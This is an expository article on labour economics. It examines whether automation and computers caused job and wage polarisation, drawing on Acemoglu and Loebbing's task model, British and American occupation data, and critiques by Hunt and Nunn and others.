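The model has four possible outcomes: interior automation, low-skill automation, high-skill automation (machines do every task above some level of complexity) and no automation (machines cost too much to use for any task).

If the productivity requirement holds at the bottom and its mirror image holds at the top, machines first take over tasks in the middle. The effects of further declines in machine prices still depend on how workers compare with machines at the two extremes.

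| Relative to machines, the least skilled are better at | Relative to machines, the most skilled are better at | Where automation ends up |
|---|---|---|
| The most complex task | The most complex task | It reaches the bottom and becomes low-skill |
| The simplest task | The most complex task | It stays interior at any price |
| The simplest task | The simplest task | It reaches the top and becomes high-skill |

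The top row is less odd than it looks, because it depends on how workers compare with machines at each task. A kitchen porter would do legal work badly, but a dishwashing machine cannot do it at all, so relative to the machine the porter is better at law than at washing dishes. The middle row is the extreme case of Autor's explanation, in which simple manual work is so hard for machines that they would not be worth using for it however far their price fell. In that case, polarisation could continue indefinitely.

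In the top-row case, the automated range spreads in both directions until it reaches the simplest task. The workers below it then have to move to tasks more complex than any that machines do. Every worker moves up the range of tasks, and the skill premium grows at every skill level. The gap between top and bottom pay starts to widen earlier, when the automated range gets close to the bottom. So a steady fall in the price of machines can first reduce the premium for middle skill over low skill and later increase it. Anyone who expects the old pattern to continue is assuming that automation is still at an early stage of this process.

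As the workforce becomes more skilled, low-skill workers become scarcer and their pay rises, so it becomes worth automating their tasks sooner. Acemoglu and Loebbing show that when such a change triggers low-skill automation, wage growth is hump-shaped across the skill range, with the fastest growth somewhere in the middle. The least skilled workers' real wages still rise, because scarcity raises their pay more than competition from machines lowers it.

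### Why premiums shrink below the automated range and grow above it

In the model, pay rises with skill at the same rate as productivity in the task that workers at that skill level perform. If pay rose more slowly, employers would hire slightly more skilled workers for that task, and if it rose faster, they would hire slightly less skilled ones.

Skill matters more in complex tasks, so pay rises more steeply with skill among people who do complex work than among people who do simple work. Interior automation pushes everyone below a certain skill level into simpler tasks, where extra skill earns less, and everyone above that level into more complex tasks, where it earns more. Wages grow slowest for workers at that level, who compete with machines at both edges of the automated range.

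In the three-group example, the U-shape disappeared when middle-skill workers had the same advantage over low-skill workers in every nearby task. Acemoglu and Loebbing's first assumption excludes that case, so the dip in wage growth cannot vanish while automation stays in the interior of the task range. The dip can be very shallow, however, if skill differences matter only slightly more in complex tasks.

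None of this makes pay fall as skill rises. In the version that Acemoglu and Loebbing fit to American data, *s* is also a worker's position in the wage ranking, and the slope of log pay is

2.6 − 5*s* + 8*x*

For a worker at the 20th percentile (*s* = 0.2) in a task of complexity 0.05, the slope is 2, so moving up one percentile adds about 2 per cent to pay. If automation pushes that worker down to a task of complexity 0.03, the gain shrinks to 1.84 per cent. It can't turn negative, because the slope is positive for workers below the 52nd percentile even in the simplest task. Above that point, the slope could be negative only in fairly simple tasks, and automation moves those workers towards complex ones.

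*Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) cites the model as a foundation for a "barbell effect" within a single skill category, which stretches the result. Each worker in the model does one task, so the result has no bearing on the mix of skills inside a job. And although the least skilled workers fall behind less than those just above them, gaining a little more skill at the bottom of the range raises wages by less than it used to.

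### Whose real pay falls

The effects described so far are on relative pay. Automation also makes production cheaper, which raises demand for all the tasks that people still do. A worker's real wage falls only if the loss of tasks to machines outweighs this productivity effect.

Average pay always rises in the model. For a small fall in the cost of capital, the percentage gain in the average wage is

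α ÷ (1 − α) × the percentage fall in the cost of capital

where α is capital's share of output. With a share of 16 per cent, which is the American figure for equipment and software in 1980, a 1 per cent fall in cost raises the average wage by about 0.19 per cent. With a share of 1 per cent, the gain is only about 0.01 per cent. Early automation therefore brings almost no general benefit, while the workers nearest the machines lose a lot. When the first task is just becoming worth automating, their wage falls by the same percentage as the cost of capital. The gains accumulate as machines do more tasks, and eventually they can be large enough to raise everybody's pay.

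Acemoglu and Loebbing find that competing with machines would force workers to accept the economic conditions of slave labour only if their strengths and weaknesses across tasks closely matched those of machines, and such workers may not exist. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had written in 1950 that anyone who competes with an automatic machine must accept those conditions. The result that average pay must rise relies on competitive markets, constant returns to scale and a cost of capital that does not go up as firms buy more of it.

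### How deep the dip is in American data

Acemoglu and Loebbing matched their model to the American wage distribution of 1980 and to Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's 2022 estimates of how automation alone changed wages up to 2016–17. In the model, they cut the cost of capital by 79 per cent, as much as the real cost of equipment and software fell between 1980 and 2016. The table gives changes in log wage ratios, where 0.01 is about 1 per cent.

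| Wage ratio | Estimated effect of automation | Calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| 30th percentile to 10th | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Median to 30th percentile | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| 90th percentile to median | +0.16 | +0.16 |

Over 36 years, automation lowered pay at the 30th percentile by about 2 per cent relative to the 10th, or 30 cents an hour for somebody earning 15 dollars. It raised pay at the 90th percentile by about 17 per cent relative to the median. The left side of the U is so shallow that the main effect of automation in these estimates is the one the older skill-bias account predicts, a widening gap between high earners and everyone else.

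The workers who did worst were also nearer the 30th percentile than the median, which fits poorly with the usual account. Adding the first two rows gives a change of +0.01 in the log 50/10 ratio, so the median gained slightly on the 10th percentile. By the usual measure, wage polarisation requires this ratio to fall, so these estimates show none.

This kind of data may also be too imprecise to establish a difference of 0.02. In a February 2024 draft, Acemoglu and Loebbing explain that the targets come from estimates for 500 demographic groups, defined by education, age, sex, race and whether people were born abroad. They placed each group at the percentile of its average wage in 1980, drew a smooth curve through the results and read off four points, which the calibration treats as exact.

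The close fit is weaker support for the theory than it appears, because Acemoglu and Loebbing chose six parameters to match seven figures, including all three in the table. One parameter sets where along the range of tasks machines are most productive, and they chose its value to put the dip in the right place. The exercise shows that interior automation could produce a pattern of this size, but not whether low pay or technical difficulty kept machines away from the bottom.

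If anything, the published parameters suggest that machines are absent from the very simplest tasks mainly because those tasks are technically difficult to automate, and that low wages are a minor reason. The parameters imply that machines are roughly 3,000 times less productive in the simplest task than in their best one, while the least skilled workers are equally productive in both. By comparison, median pay in 1980 was about 1.8 times pay at the 10th percentile. Low wages can still affect where exactly the automated range stops in the calibrated economy.

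The same parameters make machines practically useless at the most complex tasks. Acemoglu and Loebbing model machine productivity as a quadratic in logs, and a curve of that shape that bends sharply enough to fit the wage data falls steeply at high complexity. This steep fall also puts the calibrated economy clearly in the top row of the earlier table, where automation eventually moves down. We can therefore infer very little from a dip in pay growth near the 30th percentile about how good machines could become at the hardest work.

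The dip also depends on the other inputs. Acemoglu and Loebbing assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks, rather than between kinds of worker, of 0.5. If it is 0.3 and everything else stays the same, the median wage falls 3 per cent relative to the 30th percentile instead of rising 3 per cent. At 0.7 it rises about 8 per cent. Alternative price indexes, which put the fall in capital costs at 74 or 85 per cent, matter less.

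In the model, median pay also rises by 0.3 log points, or about 35 per cent, whereas the estimated effect of automation alone is close to zero. Acemoglu and Loebbing attribute the difference to deepening, their term for machines improving at tasks they already do. Deepening raises output without displacing anybody, and the estimates they were matching leave it out.

Adding a minimum wage to the model removes part of the U. When the Acemoglu and Loebbing draft includes the actual American wage floors of 1980 and 2016, pay at the very bottom grows more slowly than pay around the 20th or 30th percentile. Cheaper capital raises wages generally, so the minimum wage holds up fewer of them and inequality grows across the whole range. This version understates the initial gap between the median and the 10th percentile, so it isn't clearly the better one. But the part of the result that distinguishes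 polarisation from a general rise in inequality evidently depends on whether the model includes a minimum wage.

### Cheaper machines, a higher wage floor and fewer low-skill workers

Acemoglu and Loebbing then use the calibrated model to simulate a further 79 per cent fall in the cost of capital from its 2016 level. Wage growth is still U-shaped, so the economy has not yet reached low-skill automation. But compared with 1980 to 2016, machines move further down the range of tasks and the gap between top and bottom pay widens more. A separate AI scenario widens it further. Real wages rise even at the bottom, but only because of deepening. Without it, median pay would stay roughly the same and pay at the bottom would fall considerably.

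In another experiment, the minimum wage rises from $10.35, the average across American states in 2022, to $16.10, the highest in force that year. Pay rises by up to 10 per cent at the bottom and falls by up to 5 per cent at the top. Machines take over some low-skill tasks, and total employment drops by about 10 per cent, all of it among the lowest-paid.

That employment figure depends on the model's assumption that employers have no power to set wages. Under that assumption, anyone who produces less than the new minimum loses their job. Where employers can set wages and pay people less than they produce, a higher minimum can raise pay with fewer job losses, or none. In an interview about his paper with Acemoglu, Loebbing said the result does not mean minimum wages are bad policy, only that governments should consider how minimum wages affect the incentive to automate.

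The last experiment removes 10 per cent of workers from the bottom fifth of the wage distribution, and a gradually smaller share up to the 40th percentile, as a severe restriction on immigration might. Total labour supply falls by 3 per cent, low-skill pay rises by about 3 per cent, and pay at the top falls by slightly more than 1 per cent. Here too, more low-skill tasks are automated, which limits how much the remaining workers gain from being scarce.

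### More than one kind of skill

The single scale of skill is the assumption most open to doubt, given how poorly a book-keeper's abilities transfer to care work. Acemoglu and Loebbing show that the model can accommodate two kinds of skill, abstract and manual. Suppose a worker's productivity in task *x* is

(abstract skill)^*x* × (manual skill)^(1−*x*)

so that the simplest task uses only manual skill and the most complex only abstract skill. Workers can then be ranked by the ratio of their abstract skill to their manual skill, and those with a higher ratio do the more complex tasks. The results about which tasks machines take, and about how premiums change, still hold along this ranking.

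But workers who rank higher no longer necessarily earn more. Suppose a book-keeper has abstract skill of 4 and manual skill of 2, while a care assistant has abstract skill of 2 and manual skill of 4. The book-keeper ranks higher, with a ratio of abstract to manual skill of 2 against 0.5, but produces half as much in the simplest task. If manual skill declines along the ranking, pay among workers in the simplest tasks can decline too, and interior automation steepens that decline by pushing those workers into even simpler tasks. A true wage valley is therefore possible in this framework. The calibration excludes it by making more skilled workers better at every task, or at least at every task they are likely to do.

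Modeling workers as having two skills also weakens the link between the theory and wage data. People with the same ratio of the two skills do the same task, but one may be twice as good at it and earn twice as much. A given wage percentile would then include some people whose tasks are close to the automated range and others whose tasks are far from it. A sharp dip along the model's own ranking could therefore look faint across wage percentiles, which is one way to defend the theory against estimates that show only a shallow dip.

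*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) develops this point, arguing that the effect of automation on inequality depends on how workers' skills correlate across tasks. People use a tool for a task when it is better at that task than they are, so it helps the people who are weakest at it. The tool initially reduces inequality if those people are also weak at everything else, but may increase it if they are strong at other tasks. The correlation within one firm can differ from the correlation across a whole population, so an experiment in a single workplace may be a poor guide to the effect on the economy.

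The assumption that machines take over one unbroken range of tasks seems less important for predicting which tasks are automated. Acemoglu and Loebbing drop it in their draft and still find that machines leave the simplest and most complex tasks to people at first, then reach the simplest ones later under the same conditions. However, machines could then take over several separate ranges, and the extended proof does not cover the effects on pay. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Low-Skill and High-Skill Automation*, machines can displace both low-skill and high-skill workers. With two automated ranges, the workers between them would compete with machines doing both simpler and more complex tasks, and the effects on pay across skill levels would form a single U-shape only by chance.

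Acemoglu and Loebbing's model also takes the number of workers at each skill level as given. In *Immiserizing Automation*, Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) consider careers in which people learn in junior jobs and move on to better ones. Automating the junior tasks makes these careers less attractive by delaying earnings, so fewer people enter them and experienced workers become scarcer. If the machines save only a little money, long-run output falls. In Acemoglu and Loebbing's model, cheaper capital always raises output and average pay, partly because the supply of experienced workers does not depend on who does the junior jobs.

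## Job polarisation: whether middle-wage jobs shrank

The third step of the argument is that demand for labour shifted from middle-wage jobs towards both low-wage and high-wage ones. This concerns the number of jobs, so economists can test it without knowing what happened to pay. Nearly every study finds that the share of employment in middle-wage occupations fell and the share in high-wage occupations rose. Economists disagree about whether low-wage occupations also grew, which would favour routine bias over the older account of skill bias.

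Most of the evidence comes from one kind of chart. To draw it, economists rank occupations by their average wage in an early year, such as 1980, and divide the ranking into 100 groups that each contain 1 per cent of that year's workers. Small occupations share a group, while a large one such as secretarial work can fill up to four. The economists then calculate how much each group's share of employment had changed by a later year. If an occupation fills two groups and grows from 2 to 3 per cent of employment, each group gains half a percentage point. Finally, they plot the 100 changes and draw a smooth curve through them. Skill bias would produce a curve that rises from left to right, and job polarisation produces a U-shaped one.

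The chart ranks occupations by their pay in the first year only, so it doesn't show later pay. It assigns everyone in an occupation the average wage, so a well-paid cook is counted as a low-wage worker. The comparison is also valid only if the occupational categories mean the same thing in both years.

### Britain, Europe and American local labour markets

Goos and Manning ranked about 370 British occupations by their median wage in 1979. They found that over the next two decades the top fifth of the ranking gained a lot of employment, the bottom tenth gained a little, and the middle lost some. Some of these occupations fit the theory of routine-biased technical change better than others.

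| Occupation | Pay in 1979, as a share of the median | Change in employment, 1979–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout operators | 65% | +94% |
| Kitchen porters | 66% | −20% |
| Cleaners | 70% | −24% |
| Care assistants | 77% | +419% |
| Print compositors | 112% | −75% |
| Grinding-machine setters | 117% | −86% |
| Software engineers | 164% | +405% |
| Coal-face workers | 172% | −93% |

Care work, printing and software all fit the routine-task explanation well. But cleaning, a standard example of manual work that computers cannot do, lost almost a quarter of its workers. The number of checkout operators nearly doubled, although Autor and colleagues counted cashiers among the workers whose tasks computers took over. Coal-face workers earned more than software engineers in 1979, so their disappearance reduced the number of jobs at the top of the pay range, and it had little to do with computers.

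The strength of the pattern depends on how researchers count and group jobs. In Goos and Manning's main estimate, employment growth is lower in better-paid jobs up to roughly the median wage, and 53 per cent of workers hold jobs in that range. When they counted hours instead of people, the figure dropped to 28 per cent, presumably because many of the new low-wage jobs were part-time. For women alone, the U-shape is statistically significant only when Goos and Manning split each occupation by industry.

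They also dropped the assumption that everyone in an occupation earns the same. Using 1976 data, they calculated the fraction of each occupation's workers who came from each percentile of the wage distribution. They then held those fractions fixed and let each occupation grow or shrink as it actually did up to 1995. This method predicts rising employment below the 11th percentile and above the 86th, and falling employment in between.

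*Job Polarisation in the UK*, which followed a single group of Britons between 1981 and 2004, also found occupational changes that fit the loss of routine work. But it criticises the popular image of an hourglass, because the largest number of jobs was still in the middle of the wage range. Job polarisation only requires the middle to be shrinking, so it can occur while the middle is still large.

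Goos and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 16 Western European countries taken together. Between 1993 and 2010, the employment share of the lowest-paid occupations rose by 3.7 percentage points and that of the highest-paid rose by 5.6, while the share of those in between fell by 9.3. The Resolution Foundation's *Looking through the hourglass* (2015) cites this work as evidence that the routineness of jobs explains the shifts well. In their review of the field, *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?* (2019), Hunt and Nunn note that high-wage occupations expanded in every rich country, but that sociologists classify some countries as upgrading rather than polarising because their low-wage occupations shrank.

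National totals cannot show why middle-wage jobs declined, so David Autor and David Dorn, in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs* (2013), compared 722 commuting zones, which are clusters of American counties where most residents also work. If computers were responsible, the zones with the most routine work in 1980 should have changed the most. Jaimovich and Siu (2017), in *How automation and other forms of IT affect the middle class*, report that Autor and Dorn found this pattern. Zones that began with more routine work adopted more personal computers per employee, and by 2005 they had seen a larger shift of workers without a college education into service jobs such as cooking, cleaning, security and care. Nationally, the service share of hours worked by people with no college education rose from about 13 to about 20 per cent.

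In Autor and Dorn's theory, pay in these service jobs depends on how easily goods can replace services. Computers make goods cheaper and push routine workers out of producing them. A cheaper television is a poor substitute for a haircut, so people may use some of the savings to buy services. Demand for service workers can then grow fast enough to raise their pay, even while former routine workers compete for the same jobs. If goods were a close substitute for services, people would buy more goods instead, and service pay would fall behind.

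More recently, Jan Eeckhout, Christoph Hedtrich and Roberto Pinheiro compared cities with different labour costs. A computer costs about the same everywhere, but a book-keeper in New York needs a wage that covers New York rents, so an employer there saves more by replacing one with a computer. Smith (2026), in *IT investment and the earnings distribution*, reports their evidence from more than 200,000 American workplaces in 2015. Firms in expensive cities spent more on information technology per worker, and jobs in book-keeping, data entry and administration declined faster there. These jobs were more common in high-rent cities than elsewhere in 1990, but less common by 2015.

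Eeckhout and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution between information technology and labour at 2.5 for routine office work and 0.87 for jobs such as science and engineering. When computers get cheaper, firms therefore replace book-keepers far more readily than engineers. In their model, the 65 per cent fall in the price of information technology after 1990 explains about 30 per cent of the gap in routine job losses between expensive and cheap cities. The estimate doesn't cover the decline that all cities shared, but it supports Acemoglu and Loebbing's point that employers automate first where labour is expensive relative to what it produces.

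### How new occupation codes created growth at the bottom

Hunt and Nunn, who published a revised version of their paper in 2022 as *Has U.S. employment really polarized?*, argue that changes in occupation codes produce much of the U-shaped pattern in US job growth. The US Census Bureau redefines its codes every ten years. The 1980 and 2000 revisions were so extensive that many occupations jump in size when the codes change, even in the list of 330 matched occupations that most researchers use. The 2000 revision makes low-wage occupations look bigger. Census-based charts for the 1990s use old codes at the start and new ones at the end, so some of the growth they show in low-wage jobs comes from the change in codes.

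Hunt and Nunn could measure the effect of the new occupation codes because the government's monthly household survey gave the same workers both old and new codes from 2000 to 2002. With the old codes throughout, low-wage occupations barely grew in the 1990s. When they switched only the final year to the new codes, those occupations appeared to grow considerably, much as they do in the published charts.

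They then linked the series across the breaks and defined low-wage occupations as the worst-paid ones that together employed a tenth of workers in 1983. These occupations' share of employment had no trend until about 2002, rose until about 2012 and then lost most of that gain. The series excludes health and nursing aides, a large group on the boundary of the low-wage category. Their numbers grew quickly as the population aged and as Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, began paying more generously for home care in 2000.

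The evidence on the 2000 revision is hard to dismiss because it compares the same workers in the same year, with only their occupational labels changed. The correction for the survey's 1994 redesign is rougher and assumes that nothing unusual happened to employment that year.

The usual charts showed low-skill jobs shrinking in the 1980s and growing in the 1990s, which seemed to explain why pay gaps also behaved differently in the two decades. In *Job Polarization in the U.S.*, Lefter and Sand (2011) matched the occupation codes in two other ways, and both times the contrast disappeared. Occupations had shifted in much the same way in each decade, so the shifts could not explain why pay gaps behaved differently. Lefter and Sand also found that growth in low-skill jobs depended heavily on how they ranked occupations by skill. From 1970 to 2002, they still found growth in high-skill jobs and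 decline in some middle-skill ones.

Even where a U-shaped pattern exists, occupations are widely scattered around it. The Economic Policy Institute's *Are the job polarization data robust?* examined the 1990s, the decade that best fits the pattern. Of the 33 lowest-paid groups of occupations, 12 lost employment share, and 8 of the 34 groups in the middle gained it. A curve fitted to the points accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation between groups in the 1990s and 7 per cent in the 2000s. The scatter is a fair criticism of charts that show the curve without the points, but a weaker criticism of the theory, in which job growth depends on how routine the work is and pay is only a rough guide to that.

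Hunt and Nunn conclude from the timing that computers cannot be the cause of both job polarisation and rising wage inequality, because computer use and inequality had both been growing since long before 2002. That conclusion is sound for the growth in low-wage jobs, but it does not show that computers had no effect on middle-wage occupations, which were losing share throughout. Jaimovich and Siu, who classify jobs by task instead of by pay, find that routine occupations fell from 56 per cent of American employment in 1982 to 40 per cent in 2017. Non-routine cognitive work rose from 29 to 40 per cent, and non-routine manual work from 15 to 19. Nearly all the growth in manual work came after 2002, which is consistent with when Hunt and Nunn date the growth in low-wage jobs.

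The losses also came in bursts. In Jaimovich and Siu's data, 88 per cent of the fall in routine employment per head occurred within 12 months of a recession. Routine jobs used to return during recoveries, but since the late 1980s they have not. A steady fall in the price of computing cannot produce these bursts by itself, but firms may wait for a slump before they reorganise.

### Sorting workers by their own pay

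Hunt and Nunn also object that an occupation's average wage is a poor guide to what its workers earn, which would be a problem even if the codes had never changed. In 1983 only 3 of the 330 occupations had an average wage at or below the 10th percentile of individual wages, and only 5 had one below the 20th. Middle earners are spread across the whole ranking. Workers between the 40th percentile and the median, who are a tenth of all workers, made up at most 17 per cent of any of the chart's 100 groups.

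They therefore sorted individual workers into four bins by hourly wage, using inflation-adjusted cut-offs that split the 1979 workforce into quarters. By 2018 the top bin, above $25.25 in 2018 dollars, had grown from 25 to 35 per cent of workers. The bottom bin, at $11.71 or less, rose to 30 per cent in the mid-1980s and then fell to 18 per cent by 2018. The two middle bins together shrank from 50 to about 47 per cent, and on balance their workers moved up.

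Women moved steadily from the lower bins to the upper ones until about 2003. Men moved down during the 1980s, recovered some ground between 1992 and 2003 and have moved little since. Changes in workers' age and education might have hidden some polarisation, so Hunt and Nunn recalculated the shares with both held at their 1979 levels. The bottom bin would then have grown considerably and the upper two would have shrunk, which is a general downward shift rather than the U-shaped change that polarisation would produce.

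With fixed cut-offs, a 20 per cent rise in all wages would move a worker on $10 an hour out of the bottom bin, even though their wage had not risen relative to anyone else's. So Hunt and Nunn also measured how far wages were from the median. They found that between 1973 and 2018, wages in the upper half moved further above the median, while those in the lower half stayed about as far below it.

Wage bins are the better way to measure whether fewer Americans earn middle wages. The routine-work account, however, is about tasks, and Hunt and Nunn accept that occupations are informative about those. Their more damaging point is that 86 per cent of the growth in the variance of hourly wages from 1973 to 2018 occurred within detailed occupations, so even perfect data on occupations would be a weak basis for conclusions about pay.

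### Replies to the critics

Hunt and Nunn require the low-wage share to rise, but other researchers speak of polarisation whenever the middle grows more slowly than both ends. By that looser standard, the United States was polarising before 2002, since the low-wage share held steady while the middle declined. The steady low-wage share matters because skill bias predicts that low-wage occupations should have shrunk. But these series leave out farm work, as most of this research does. When Hunt and Nunn added it, the low-wage share fell clearly until 1999.

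In a 2019 lecture on the past and future of work, Autor replied that a more educated workforce may hide what happened to workers without a college degree. A growing proportion of Americans without a degree work in low-wage occupations, and employment within this group has polarised. But non-graduates in low-wage occupations have declined as a share of all employment, because there are fewer non-graduates. Hunt and Nunn confirm both facts and concede that rising education might be masking polarisation, but see no convincing way to test this.

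Autor also suggested that the Economic Policy Institute should weight occupations by hours worked. When it did, the fit of the curve for the 1990s hardly changed.

The comparison of local labour markets is probably the best defence against the objection that new occupation codes inflated service employment. New codes would have inflated it everywhere, but Autor and Dorn found that it grew more in areas that had more routine work to begin with. Relabelling could produce that result only if it had affected those areas more than others. Their evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that losing routine work pushes people into services than for the claim that low-wage jobs grew nationally before 2002.

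### Factories, incomes and the supply of workers

The share of middle-wage jobs could also shrink without machines replacing routine tasks in particular. Suppose that out of 100 workers, 30 have low-wage service jobs, 40 have middle-wage factory jobs and 30 have high-wage service jobs. Output per factory worker doubles, but people want only 50 per cent more goods, so factories need only 30 workers. If the other ten divide evenly between low-wage and high-wage service jobs, the middle-wage share falls from 40 to 30 per cent and the other two shares each rise from 30 to 35 per cent.

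Economists call shifts in employment between industries structural change. In *Job Polarization and Structural Change* (2018), Zsófia Bárány and Christian Siegel argue that these shifts have been reducing the share of middle-wage jobs in the United States since the 1950s, before most workplaces had computers.

Goos and Manning divided the change in each occupation's share of British employment between 1979 and 1999 into the part that came from changes within industries and the part that came from some industries growing faster than others.

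| Occupation group | Total change (percentage points) | Inside industries | Between industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | +5.6 | +5.3 | +0.3 |
| Craft workers | −7.9 | −3.5 | −4.4 |
| Machine operators | −5.2 | −1.4 | −3.8 |
| Clerical workers | −2.1 | −5.4 | +3.3 |
| Personal and protective services | +3.5 | +1.7 | +1.8 |

Shrinking industries account for more than 60 per cent of the combined loss among craft workers and machine operators. Clerical jobs, by contrast, lost share even though the industries that employ many clerks were growing, because employers across the economy cut back on them. Cheap computers can explain this decline in clerical work, but structural change cannot.

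The split does not separate technology from other causes, because automation is one reason factories need fewer people. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) show in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* that productivity grew faster in American manufacturing than in the rest of the economy from 1970 to the early 2000s, when blue-collar jobs declined fastest. Some of that growth came from computer-controlled machine tools, which replaced routine work.

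Rising incomes provide another explanation. As people get richer, they spend a smaller share of their money on food, and perhaps on manufactured goods, but they continue to want more health care and education. Comin, Danieli and Mestieri (2020), in *Income-driven Labor Market Polarization*, argue that the things richer people buy more of tend to come from sectors with many low-skill and many high-skill jobs. A hospital, for example, employs both porters and surgeons. Rising incomes, whatever their cause, would then increase employment in both kinds of job. Like structural change, this helps explain why low-skill and high-skill jobs grew, but not why employers would cut clerks within an industry.

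The mix of jobs may also depend on which workers are available. Goos and Manning found that changes in the age and sex of the British workforce explain only a small part of the U-shaped pattern of job growth across the wage distribution. *The anatomy of job polarisation in the UK* (Salvatori, 2015) argues that several puzzles cast doubt on routine-biased change as the dominant cause, and that recent changes in labour supply deserve more attention. One puzzle is that American employment in the 2000s grew in the lowest-wage jobs without showing the full U-shape.

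### The end of job polarisation in the United States

Researchers still disagree about whether jobs polarised in the 2000s. The Economic Policy Institute, using the standard method, found no overall polarisation. Deming and colleagues, who sort occupations into three broad pay groups, found large gains at both the bottom and the top between 2000 and 2010, and Hunt and Nunn's curve for those years is also a clear U. All of them find growth at the bottom, so they must disagree about how much the top grew.

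Researchers agree more about what followed. In Deming and colleagues' figures, polarisation was much weaker between 2010 and 2016 and then stopped. From 2016 to 2022 low-wage and middle-wage occupations each lost about 2 percentage points of employment, while high-wage occupations gained slightly more than 4. A curve through those changes would slope upwards, as skill bias predicts. Deming and colleagues again conclude in the 2025 version of their study that the American labour market is no longer polarising.

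Part of the reason is that service jobs stopped growing. Employment in food service, cleaning, security and personal care levelled off in the early 2010s, and health support is the only service occupation that employs a clearly larger share of workers than it did twenty years ago. Retail sales, another large source of low-wage work, shrank from 7.5 to 5.7 per cent of employment between 2013 and 2023, a loss of 850,000 jobs in an economy that added more than 19 million. Meanwhile, the share of employment in office and administrative jobs continued to fall, by 12 per cent in the decade to 2012 and by 22 per cent in the next.

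Deming and colleagues think the immediate cause of the stall in services was that low-paid labour became scarcer and more expensive. They link the decline in retail to online sellers' use of predictive software to manage stock and recommend products. Both explanations fit Acemoglu and Loebbing's prediction that automation eventually reaches the bottom of the skill range, but neither establishes it. Employment in restaurants and personal care fell in 2020 because of the pandemic and had only partly recovered by 2024. However, Hunt and Nunn's low-wage series stopped rising around 2012, so the change began well before the pandemic.

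Deming and colleagues add up the changes in every occupation group's share of employment, decade by decade, and find that 1990 to 2017 was the most stable period since 1880. By comparison, farming's share of American employment fell from 40 per cent around 1900 to less than 2 per cent today. The loss of middle-wage jobs was serious for the people affected, but computers have not yet changed the mix of American jobs as much as tractors and electricity did.

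### Why job polarisation need not polarise wages

In Goos and Manning's British data, job growth at both ends of the pay scale appears to have widened the gap between low and median wages. They calculated how the wage distribution would have changed if pay in every job had stayed the same and only the numbers in each job had moved. In the published version, they report that this alone would have produced about a third of the actual rise in the 50/10 ratio and half of the rise in the 90/50 ratio. Adding low-wage jobs lowers the wage at the 10th percentile and so moves it further from the median, whereas wage polarisation would bring the two closer.

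Pay within each job also changes when displaced workers arrive. Suppose a town has 30 service workers earning 10 an hour, 40 clerks earning 16 and 30 professionals earning 30. New software eliminates ten clerical jobs and lowers the remaining clerks' pay to 14. Two of the displaced clerks become professionals, whose pay stays at 30, and eight take service jobs. The town now has 38 service workers, 30 clerks and 32 professionals, a clear case of job polarisation.

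The 38 service workers' earnings depend on how much the town spends on their labour. The town spent 300 an hour before the software arrived.

| Spending on service labour, per hour | Service wage | Median wage ÷ 10th-percentile wage |
|---|---|---|
| Before: 300 | 10.0 | 1.60 |
| After, unchanged: 300 | 7.9 | 1.77 |
| After, up by about a quarter: 380 | 10.0 | 1.40 |
| After, up by half: 450 | 11.8 | 1.18 |

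If spending does not change, the extra workers drive the service wage down by 21 per cent, and the lowest-paid fall further behind the median, even though the median is also falling. If spending rises by half, perhaps because the professionals eat out more, the gap between service workers' and clerks' wages narrows and wages polarise. The number of people in each job is the same in all three outcomes, so a reader could not distinguish them from a chart of employment.

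## Wage polarisation in the United States

Wage records can show which of these outcomes occurred. The main American source is the Current Population Survey, in which the government contacts about 60,000 households a month and asks a quarter of them about earnings. The table takes its figures from the Economic Policy Institute's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled*, which tracks real hourly pay at three points in the wage distribution from 1979 to 2025. The institute campaigns for higher minimum wages and stronger unions, but it calculated these figures from this survey.

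| Period | Growth at 10th percentile | Growth at median | Growth at 90th percentile | 50/10 ratio at end | 90/50 ratio at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 (start) | – | – | – | 1.74 | 1.99 |
| 1979–1987 | −16% | +1% | +8% | 2.11 | 2.12 |
| 1987–2000 | +13% | +5% | +11% | 1.96 | 2.25 |
| 2000–2012 | +3% | +4% | +13% | 1.98 | 2.45 |
| 2012–2019 | +15% | +10% | +12% | 1.90 | 2.50 |
| 2019–2025 | +15% | +7% | +7% | 1.76 | 2.51 |

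Wages polarise when the 50/10 ratio falls and the 90/50 ratio rises. This clearly happened between 1987 and 2000, and to a lesser degree between 2012 and 2019. In the early 1980s both ratios rose because pay at the bottom collapsed. Between 2000 and 2012 the 50/10 ratio barely moved while the 90/50 ratio rose quickly. Since 2019 the 50/10 ratio has fallen a lot and the 90/50 ratio has hardly changed.

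Wages followed two different patterns between 1987 and 2000. Up to 1996, real pay rose by about 2 per cent at the 10th percentile and 3 per cent at the 90th, but fell by almost 3 per cent at the median. This is consistent with routine-biased technical change, though the changes were small. Over the next four years, pay rose by 11 per cent at the 10th percentile and by about 8 per cent at both the median and the 90th, so low-paid workers gained relative to both.

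### How Autor, Katz and Kearney found the U-shape

The case for wage polarisation began as a reply to economists who thought rising inequality was a one-off event of the early 1980s. In *The Polarization of the U.S. Labor Market*, Autor, Katz and Kearney (2006) calculated hourly wage growth at each percentile for two periods, weighting workers by their hours. From 1973 to 1988, growth rose almost linearly from the bottom of the distribution to the top. From 1988 to 2004, pay grew faster in the bottom quarter than in the middle half, and fastest in the top quarter. They estimated that the 50/10 ratio fell by about 4 per cent between 1987 and 2004. The Economic Policy Institute's series shows a fall of about 7 per cent, so the estimate depends on how one processes the survey data.

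*Trends in U.S. Wage Inequality* (Autor, Katz and Kearney, 2008) added the weekly earnings of full-time, year-round workers back to 1963. It also tested whether the pattern came from changes in who was working, because pay varies more in an older and better-educated workforce even if employers reward every type of worker as before. It reweighted the sample to hold the mix of workers constant and found that the gap between high and middle earners still grew. At the bottom, the changing mix had widened pay differences among workers with similar schooling and experience, which hid part of the narrowing.

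Autor, Katz and Kearney found that from 1963 to 2005 as a whole, wages grew faster at higher percentiles rather than following a U-shape. The increase in growth was almost linear across the whole distribution for women, and above about the 30th percentile for men.

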